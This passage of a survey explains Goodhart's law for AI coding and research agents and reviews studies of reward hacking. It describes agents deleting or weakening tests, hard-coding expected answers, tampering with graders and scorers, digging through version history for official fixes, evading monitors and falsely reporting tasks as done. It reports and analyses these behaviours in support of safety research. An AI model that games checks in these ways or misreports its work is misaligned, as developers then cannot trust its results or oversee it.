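The simplest real case of selection is to have a model write programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They accepted or rejected programs using the original tests from two sets of short programming tasks, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using much larger test suites.

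Some wrong programs passed the original tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers, which went unnoticed because the tests contained only whole numbers. More attempts cannot reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong, so that chance sets a ceiling on accuracy. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and several could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

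The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts, although the attempts were independent. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and an attempt at one of these is correct 80% of the time and wrong but passing 1% of the time. On the hard tasks, an attempt is correct 1% of the time and wrong but passing 3% of the time. With one attempt per task, about 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually yields a passing program, and 38% of the accepted programs are wrong, nearly all on the hard tasks.

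If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, Stroebl and colleagues found that it was best to stop after five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested this way. More selection always helped in the table above, but there the developer had to pick one of the candidates. Here the developer can choose to deliver no program, and extra attempts do harm because they replace that outcome with a program that is probably wrong.

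### Research agents and lucky validation scores

Agents that do machine-learning research face the same problem over many more rounds. They build a model, score it on a validation set (examples set aside for comparing models), and use the result to decide what to try next. The score on a separate test set then serves as the estimate of the goal.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built at Meta for Kaggle competitions, which are public contests in predictive modelling. With an earlier agent, AIRA-dojo, choosing the final model by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that difference is also a winner's curse, because a model picked for its test score had good luck on the test set. But longer searches also ended with worse test results, which people had attributed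 to overfitting, that is, to agents adapting their models to peculiarities of the validation data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise instead. The earlier agents split the data themselves, differently on each attempt, and reported their own scores. A mediocre model could win because of an easy split, and the search would then build on it. To test this, the team split the data once, hid the labels from the agent and had a separate program do the scoring. They measured results by the agent's percentile rank among the human competitors, where 100 is the top. Between 24 and 72 hours, AIRA2 went from 56.8 to 56.3 with self-reported scores, and from 71.8 to 76.0 with the fixed, hidden evaluation.

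Choosing the final model by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by data the search had never used. If the agent had been overfitting to the validation data, choosing by the unused data should have worked clearly better. This is good evidence against overfitting at that scale, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect overfitting could become a problem with more computing power. It is weaker evidence that luck alone caused the earlier decline, because the new procedure also prevented agents from inflating their own scores and removed bugs in their scoring code, some of which had produced perfect scores whatever the data.

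A simpler version of AIRA2 comes closest to the textbook model. It made independent attempts and kept the one with the best validation score. Its percentile rank was 54.7 after 3 hours, 64.0 after 24 and 65.2 after 72. The gains shrank but did not reverse, as we would expect if the errors were light-tailed.

Validation scores can also be precise enough that luck matters little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight datasets while reusing the same validation set. The agents overfitted little. A fresh agent given only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens could largely reproduce the winning results, and a description that short can hold little information about the quirks of a validation set.

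Agents did at least as well when they learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements allowed, this yes-or-no feedback has about 14 million possible histories. That number is small enough for 5,000 validation examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the final model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy.

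The typical error is smaller. A model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 0.4 points on 5,000 examples, so the best of 50 equally good models would score about 1 point above its true accuracy. With 59 software tests and a true pass rate of 80%, the gap would be about 12 points. Both figures assume that the candidates' sampling errors are independent, but candidates scored on the same examples will share some of that error. Even so, a coding agent with a few dozen tests is much more exposed to regressional effects than a research agent with thousands of validation examples.

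Bertran and colleagues deliberately caused severe overfitting by giving agents the validation data itself and telling them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The agents could fit their models directly to the answers, so luck is no longer the main explanation.

### Patches that pass but would not be merged

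Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 proposed code changes written by AI. The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems, and 265 of them had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

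METR also submitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so their judgement is a noisy measure of the goal. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and roughly half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

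The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not conclude that they could not write acceptable patches. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

This comparison shows how far a proxy can exceed the goal without any cheating, but only part of the gap can be regressional. Tests that don't check style will overrate untidy patches however many candidates there are, which is a fixed bias rather than bad luck in selection. Researchers could isolate the regressional part by having maintainers review patches chosen as the best of 1, 10 and 100 attempts and checking whether the gap widens. METR found that the gap grew by 9.6 points a year across successive models, but calls this weak evidence. Among only the models that led the field at release, it grew by 4.1 points a year, which was not statistically significant.

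Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out in a discussion of flawed coding benchmarks, developers often write tests to check one specific change. To look for such cases, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

### Is regression to the mean Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional form doesn't belong in the taxonomy. The tallest basketball player is probably not the best, because height is an imperfect guide to ability, but it was just as imperfect before anyone selected players by it. If taller players are still better on average, height is still a good measure and no statistical regularity has collapsed. On this view, the regressional form amounts to the obvious point that people cannot perfectly optimize what they cannot perfectly measure.

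This is largely right for normal errors. The formula for the expected goal is the same before and after selection, and the correlation falls among the top candidates because their scores span a narrow range. But selection does change the average error, which in the worked example is zero across all hundred databases and nearly 1.8 for the winner.

The objection is weaker when errors are heavy-tailed. The relation between goal and proxy is still the same everywhere, but a higher score can predict a worse program, which is close to what people usually mean by Goodhart's law.

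Demski and Garrabrant call the regressional form the easiest to beat and write "just use Bayes!" To do this, a developer has to estimate how much to discount a score, and can do so by running a second test suite with independent errors on the whole batch. If programs that score 25 points above average on the first suite average 20 points above on the second, the developer should multiply a score's lead over the average by 0.8. The developer can then predict how far the winner should fall short of its first score, and a much larger shortfall points to something other than luck.

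A shortfall of the predicted size doesn't rule out other problems. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that has learned to favor long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Choosing by its ratings yields longer answers that are no better. They call this causal Goodhart, regard it as a generalization of the regressional form, and expect the two to look alike in their data. A very large shortfall is easier to interpret because luck can explain only a small part of it. With 59 tests drawn at random, luck could explain perhaps a dozen of the 65 points by which the *SpecBench* database fell short on its held-out tests. It could not explain any of the 2,900 lines in the compiler's table of stored answers.

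## Editing tests and hard-coding answers

A coding agent that deletes a failing test or hard-codes the expected answers is intervening, not getting lucky, so causal Goodhart is the obvious mechanism to consider first. Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three subtypes according to where someone intervenes in the causal chain, and the subtype affects which remedy works.

### Three places to intervene

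In a shared cause intervention, someone sets a high value for a third factor that influences both the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher whose pupils take two related tests. Teaching exam technique may raise both scores, but it also reduces differences in one of the traits that made the same pupils do well on both, so the scores correlate less than before.

For the database, the shared cause might be how closely an attempt follows the written specification. Suppose the goal and the proxy each equal this factor plus independent noise, and the factor and the two noise terms all have the same variance. The correlation between goal and proxy is then 0.5. If the developer gets every attempt to follow the specification equally closely, the correlation falls to zero, because only the noise terms still vary. The intervention can still be worth making, since the databases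 may all be better than before, but the score no longer helps the developer choose among them.

In an intermediary intervention, the goal affects the proxy through an intermediate step, and someone sets that step directly. A working database computes the right rows for a test query, and the test passes because those rows match the expected ones. An agent can instead store the expected rows and return them for that query, which passes the test without computing them. Codex did this for the C compiler with a 2,900-line table. The score then doesn't measure whether the rest of the program works.

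In the third subtype, metric manipulation, the agent changes the proxy directly without changing any of its causes, like the teacher who changes grades. Deleting a failing test is an example. If a database passes 58 of its 59 tests and the agent deletes the failing one, the score rises from 98% to 100% although the database hasn't changed.

### What a deleted test does to the evidence

In this invented example, an agent writes 1,000 patches (changes to existing code) for a bug, and 400 of them are correct. The project's one test for the bug passes 95% of the correct patches, because it is slightly too strict, and 10% of the incorrect ones. So 380 correct and 60 incorrect patches pass, which means 86% of passing patches are correct. Of the 560 patches that fail, only 20, or about 4%, are correct.

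If the agent deletes the test every time without looking at the result, all 1,000 patches pass, and 40% of them are correct, as before. A more realistic agent deletes the test only after a failure. A patch that passes this way still has a 4% chance of being correct, but a developer who sees only the pass would assume 86%.

If the agent deletes the test after one in ten failures, 56 failing patches count as passing, along with the 440 that really passed. About 2 of the 56 are correct, so the chance that a passing patch is correct falls from 86% to 77%. The developer can fully reverse this drop by running the original test again, since deleting the test didn't change the patches. Rerunning doesn't help against hard-coded answers, which pass the original tests too.

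### Harder cases

The sampling test from *Goodhart Taxonomy* compares the agent's passing programs with passing programs whose authors could not see or change the tests. It gives different results for four common shortcuts.

Special-casing means writing code that recognizes a test's input and returns the answer the test expects. Passing programs by programmers who had never seen the tests would almost never contain such code. When the code names the exact test query, it is clearly a case of causal Goodhart.

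Milder versions of hard-coding could be overfitting. Suppose the agent revises a routine for joining tables twenty times, each time fixing whichever test failed, and ends with a routine that handles the tested queries and few others. No line refers to a particular test, and a programmer without access to the tests might have written the same thing. Garrabrant counts many cases of overfitting in machine learning as extremal Goodhart, and this routine may be another. Held-out tests can't show whether access to the original tests caused the fault, because the routine would fail them either way. It would be better to check how often programmers without that access write passing programs with the same fault. If the fault is as common in their passing programs as in the agent's, the agent's access probably didn't cause it.

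An agent can also weaken an assertion, a single check within a test. It might replace "the query returns these 12 rows" with "the query returns something". In the invented example, suppose the weaker check passes 98% of correct patches and 60% of incorrect ones. A passing patch is then correct 52% of the time, which is better than the 40% for all patches but far below 86%. If the agent weakened the check to get a pass, this is metric manipulation, and the developer can no longer trust a pass as much as before. But if a person had written the weak check originally, passing patches from people who never saw it would also be correct 52% of the time. The problem would then be a poor proxy, not an intervention. Weakening an assertion can also improve a test, for example when the original required exact equality between two rounded numbers.

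Retrieving the upstream fix means finding the repair that the project's own programmers have already published and copying it. If a developer wants working software, no form of Goodhart's law need apply, because the test passes as a result of the bug being gone. If a researcher wants to measure or train the agent's ability to fix bugs, this is clearly a case of causal Goodhart. Agents that pass without access to the published fix have probably shown some skill at repairing code, but an agent that copies the fix raises its score by searching, without using that skill.

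The last shortcut concerns coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Developers use coverage as a proxy for how well the tests would catch mistakes. An agent can raise it to 100% with tests that call every function but check none of the results. These tests catch only crashes. If programmers didn't know that anyone would measure coverage, their high-coverage test suites would probably check many results, so the agent's tests are an intermediary intervention. This conclusion would be weaker in a project whose programmers habitually write tests without checks, because high coverage there would be poor evidence of good tests even without the agent.

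*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, reports how often several of these behaviours occurred. The team used an automated reviewer to examine runs in which one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, tried to fix bugs from real projects. The team had already removed some shortcuts, such as later versions of the code, from these training tasks. The model passed the final tests in 60% of runs.

| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Pass rate in those runs |
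|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing a patch around the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the scripts that run the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The two kinds of tampering are the clearest cases of causal Goodhart, and they have the lowest pass rates. These rates don't show that tampering lowers a score, because agents may tamper mostly when they are already failing, and edits to the tests have no effect when a grader runs its own copy. Retrieving the solution is the only behaviour with a pass rate well above average, and it is also the least harmful to a user. Overfitting to visible tests, the most common behaviour, is the hardest to assign to a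 mechanism because the label could cover both code that recognizes a test and code that fits it too closely.

### Laboratory tests

Most of the detailed evidence comes from tasks researchers set up to measure agents. The examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) are mainly from o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. One task asked for a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code computed the correct answer first, then compared the program's output with it. o3's program searched the running scorer for that answer and returned it, which is an intermediary intervention. The program also switched off the synchronization that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly, which is metric manipulation. On another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success.

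METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of an early o3 version's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of those problems, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR gives several possible reasons for the difference, including that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

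Both figures may be too low. METR looked for suspicious runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Together, these methods found five genuine cases in an older model's runs, but inspecting scores missed two of them and reading transcripts missed one. Some of the behaviour METR counted also didn't raise the score. On one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. Such an attempt may reveal a habit from training, but it isn't an instance of Goodhart's law because the proxy didn't change.

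In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal form, and he added that AI systems could easily avoid such errors where they were possible at all. His human examples were of people who confuse correlation with causation, like someone who eats caviar to become rich. An agent that can rewrite its own grader is an AI example, but its error, if it is one, differs from the caviar eater's. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its reward-hacking plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time, so it had apparently not mistaken a high score for good work. The developer who trusts the score gets the causal relation wrong instead, so some of these acts may also count as adversarial.

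*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by violating their instructions. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 difficult programming puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, with tests that a language model altered to contradict the written specification. In one version of each task, a single expected answer is wrong. In the other, two checks require the same call to give different results. The instructions tell agents to follow the specification, not to edit any tests, and to stop and report flawed ones.

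GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory checks. Across all eight models, the average pass rate on tasks with contradictory checks was 38%. The models cheated much less on the puzzles under the same strict instructions. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong answer.

On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which they did in more than 79% of the cases that the researchers classified. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of cases: editing tests, special-casing, keeping hidden records so that the same call could give different answers, and redefining what it means for two values to be equal. In one run, GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any text, so it matched two different expected values at once. This lies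 between the second and third subtypes, because GPT-5 left the test file alone but made the comparison inside it meaningless.

An agent that passes a test in *ImpossibleBench* must have broken its instructions, but it hasn't necessarily made the software worse. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected a faulty check in a test for the software library scikit-learn by reversing it, even though editing the test was forbidden. Special-casing does more damage. If a faulty test expects a program to report that 7 is not prime, an agent that adds an exception for 7 makes the program worse. The cheating rate counts forbidden interventions, but how much each one harms the user depends on its type.

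One experiment comes close to Garrabrant's sampling test. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the share of impossible tasks that agents passed fell to nearly zero. The passes in the main experiment therefore depended on access to the tests and can't have been lucky results of honest attempts. The few remaining passes seemed to come from general solutions that happened to allow for unexpected tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still use special-casing and redefine comparisons.

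The high rates come from tasks that agents can't pass honestly. Agents also cheat on solvable tasks, though less is known about how often. Zhong and colleagues inspected some successful runs that a monitoring model had flagged on the original tasks, and most involved cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used 103 runs of a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, and 42 of the runs ended in a successful hack.

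Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes the broadest comparison of the leading models of late 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs with cheating across those scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

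| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order near the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the top and the bottom are far too large for chance to explain. Some newer models also do better than earlier ones from the same company, as Claude Opus 5.5 does compared with Claude Opus 5. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5's 76% are not evidence of a decline, however, because honest success was impossible in the tasks used for GPT-5's figure.

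Gray Swan also measures more than test editing. According to Faisal, the benchmark counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Free space is a reasonable proxy for a tidy storage area, but the agent increased it through an action that the person setting the task would have rejected. This is also an intervention, but the measurement was accurate, and the harm came from how the agent freed the space.

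### Ordinary use

People seldom give agents deliberately contradictory tests, so rates from real work measure something different from rates on those tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions for the research organization Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Language models judged each session against detailed rubrics for two behaviours, monitor evasion and overselling. Monitor evasion means weakening tests, reviews or other oversight without the user's permission. Overselling means giving a misleading account of the work, such as calling an incomplete task done.

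In SWE-chat, the judges found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, or roughly 95 and 86 sessions. They counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two collections differ in their users, tasks and models, so neither provides a general rate for coding agents. Zhang also warns against comparing models within the data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

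In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent failed to convert one test and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user that it had converted the tests, with a green check mark. Deleting the test was metric manipulation, and because of the summary, the user didn't learn that the tests now covered less.

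Neither rate measures test editing alone, because the two categories also include merging code without authorization and claiming an approval that a reviewing agent never gave. The judges may also have missed cases, since Zhang designed the rubrics mainly to avoid false alarms about severe behaviour. Monitoring is difficult even when researchers know the right answer. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, older Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short puzzles, but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks. In one case the monitor accepted an agent's explanation that its change preserved "backward compatibility", although the change contradicted the task.

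User complaints give a rougher picture. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, draws on a website that has gathered 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labelling 217 as reward hacking, 87 as metric spoofing and 45 as test tampering. The reports are unverified, and we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. Complaints also favour harm that users easily notice, such as a deleted folder, over harm like a deleted test, which may stay hidden until the code breaks.

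Rates of about 2% in real sessions and over 50% in *ImpossibleBench* could come from the same tendency. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 4% of ordinary sessions an agent meets a test it can't pass honestly, and that it cheats in half of those sessions. It would then cheat in 2% of ordinary sessions. Checking this would require counting the ordinary sessions in which an agent met such a test, including the ones where it stopped and told the user.

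## Does pressure or opportunity drive cheating?

Two hypotheses could explain why the same agent cheats in one setting and not in another. The pressure hypothesis is that an agent cheats more the harder it optimizes, because a longer search for a high score is more likely to find an illegitimate way to get one. The opportunity hypothesis is that cheating depends on whether an easy way to cheat is visible, seems permitted or is familiar from training. If the opportunity hypothesis is right, a weak optimizer can show causal Goodhart as readily as a strong one.

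| What changes | Pressure hypothesis | Opportunity hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets more reasoning time or more attempts | Cheating rises | Little change |
| The honest task gets harder | Cheating rises | Cheating rises only if the shortcut is now cheaper by comparison |
| The shortcut gets easier to find | Little change, since a hard search would find it anyway | Cheating rises |
| The instructions forbid the shortcut | The agent looks for another route | Cheating falls |
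| The agent sees someone else's cheat | Little change | Cheating rises |

Pressure in the everyday sense, such as a prompt that threatens an agent with replacement, adds optimization pressure only if the agent responds by working harder for the score.

### Seeing a teammate cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the hypotheses and analyses in advance. The agents worked on *ImpossibleBench* puzzles, each with one wrong expected answer. Their instructions were not to bypass tests or special-case inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

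Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Single agents who got this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68, so teamwork wasn't the reason for the increase.

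Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Both groups had the same faulty test, rules, model weights and limit of 20 tool calls. The exposed agents had learned a way to pass the faulty test and had evidence that a teammate had used it and that the system had accepted the result.

Vaid varied these pieces of information separately. Showing single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating from 4 to 12 cases out of 60, so knowing a method increases cheating somewhat by itself. When teams saw a teammate's cheat with no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated. In a separate experiment that included both the labels and the sentence, 81 of 84 cheated. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment,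 an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Apparent permission greatly increases cheating, but many agents will copy a method without it.

The effect also carried over to new work. Agents went on to a second problem with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the effect seems to have mostly ended with the original conversation.

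One result fits the pressure hypothesis better. After seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed, 14% of agents cheated, even though nobody had shown them a cheat. None cheated when the record was empty. The agents may have inferred from the failures that honest work wouldn't pass, and so looked for something else.

Since no agent could pass honestly, the experiments can't show how much a teammate's example matters when honest success is possible but slow. An agent could also read the sentence about the cheat being accepted in two ways: as permission to cheat, or as information that passing the tests is what counts, which might make it pursue the score harder. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

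### A folder of answers

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gives agents a ready-made way to cheat, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* they have to invent one. It takes 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of coding and command-line problems, and adds an "admin" folder containing each task's reference solution and grading tests. Monitoring software records every time an agent opens these files. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't tell agents to keep out, so without further instructions, an agent that looks inside breaks no explicit rule.

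Each agent ran with five classes of prompt. One contained only the task. The other four added a warning about a possible vulnerability, a warning about a possible information leak, an instruction not to access files with the solution or tests, or an instruction not to read the admin folder. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | Nothing added | Possible vulnerability | Possible leak | No solution or test files | No admin folder |
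|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A sentence or two of instruction removed nearly all of the behaviour in four of the models, even though the tasks were equally hard in every column. This is what the opportunity hypothesis predicts. The result is less reassuring for developers because they can rarely name a loophole in advance. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning about a vulnerability the most realistic condition, and cheating rates under it were between 12% and 60%.

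A warning can also reveal the shortcut it is meant to prevent. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often when told that a vulnerability might exist than when told nothing, though with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, the difference could be chance. The design can't separate the effect of forbidding a shortcut from the effect of revealing it, because every added instruction did some of both. Opening a file also doesn't prove that the agent used it to raise its score. One Claude Opus 5 agent, for example, told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

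Which models cheat most varies between tests, though it should stay the same if a strong drive for high scores explained cheating. Roth and colleagues ran all of these models except Gemini on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. GLM-5.2 opened the admin folder most often of the four but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

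Changing the instructions has an even larger effect when the original ones conflict. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated, and the other five cheated in 65–100% of runs. After they added two sentences, one giving the specification priority and one saying that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs.

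Agents in the original runs may therefore have misjudged which instruction mattered more. They nearly always noted the conflict in their reasoning, but that doesn't show that they knew which instruction the user would favor. It is also unclear whether the ban or the offer of an honest way out reduced the cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested a way out by letting agents stop and flag a task for a human. On the software tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

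### Harder tasks and cheaper shortcuts

The best evidence for the pressure hypothesis comes from varying task difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play games in which they could cheat by using a hidden solution file or a planted bug. The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more. The shortcuts stayed the same, but cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

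An agent doesn't have to optimize harder for this to happen. Suppose it simply takes the cheaper route. Let h be the cost of succeeding honestly, s the cost of finding and using the shortcut, and r whatever extra cost the agent attaches to breaking a rule, all in tokens. The agent cheats if

s + r < h

If s is 50,000 and r is 200,000, the same agent works honestly when honest work takes 100,000 tokens and cheats when it takes 400,000. Hiding the shortcut raises s, forbidding it raises r, and showing the agent an accepted cheat lowers both. Real agents may not decide this way, but the formula shows why we can't use a rise in cheating with difficulty to choose between the hypotheses.

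Some evidence suggests that the effort a shortcut takes, relative to honest work, affects how often agents cheat. In the same games, Roth and colleagues found that agents cheated less when the shortcut was harder to reach. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempts to exploit the grading used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. If that ratio held at every length, a shortcut would save 55,000 to 95,000 tokens on a task that takes 100,000, and ten times as many on a task ten times as long. However, no attempt in *SWE-Marathon* earned a reward, so these figures cover only failed attempts.

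Agents also opened the admin folder more often on harder Terminal Bench tasks. Half of the first openings came in the first quarter of the run, and most came in the first half. That is early for a last resort, although in a long run an agent may already have tried honestly and failed by then. This comparison is weaker than the one with games because the tasks differ in more than difficulty. Roth and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long models took to solve them, and agents also have more time to come across the folder on longer tasks.

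Task size raises a similar problem in *SpecBench*. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out scores, measured at the 90th percentile, grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Longer programs may tempt agents to cheat more, but they also have more parts that can fail to work together, so the gap could grow without more cheating. The gap shrinks as models become more capable, which counts against the expectation that stronger optimizers cheat more.

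### Looking for answers that aren't there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested agents that had no way to look up the official fix. Gui took 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and gave each model three runs per task. The agents could read files but not change them. They had no network access, and Gui had deleted every later version of the code.

Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. Agents usually began with honest work and turned to the project's version history when they got stuck. Some looked for later versions under their ordinary names, some searched the raw storage for deleted ones, and some scanned the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a project at an old version, so the fix might still be there. It searched the stored history, tried the network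 and scanned the disk before relying on its own analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempts, apart from some package queries that Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Gui didn't test OpenAI's models.

The attempts clustered on what Gui calls the hardest problems. No model made an attempt when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice or to add a file-type label. Seven of the eight other models made at least one attempt on a task about debugging information in the LLVM compiler project.

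Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between repeated runs, which is not quite the same thing. If agents can only pass or fail a task, and they pass with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 50%, and it is 0.09 whether agents solve the task 10% or 90% of the time. The "hardest" tasks by this measure are therefore those closest to the edge of what the models can do. Such tasks may also need more exploration, which produces more commands that look like a search for the answer. Gui concedes this for a build problem where checking the installed packages was a reasonable step.

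None of these attempts could raise a score, but they count against a narrow version of the opportunity hypothesis, in which agents cheat only when they see a shortcut, because these agents went looking for one. Either they searched more widely because they were stuck, or they already knew where answers tend to be.

Gui favours the second explanation, that the models learned the habit during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answer. This is consistent with different models using similar sequences of commands. Such environments exist, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 60 that returned some form of the reference answer to the model. But Gui did not observe or vary how any of the tested models were trained. A model could also have learned the habit from public discussions of benchmark leaks, or worked it out from general knowledge of version control.

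Evidence from training points the same way but doesn't settle the question. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited flaws in its task more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on others, and coding was a large part of the models' training. The researchers say they can't tell whether the models were repeating exploits that training had rewarded or had picked up a style of reasoning that leads to exploits. Before this training, some of the models also struggled with the more complicated tasks, which made it impossible for them to cheat on those tasks.

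### Turning up the effort

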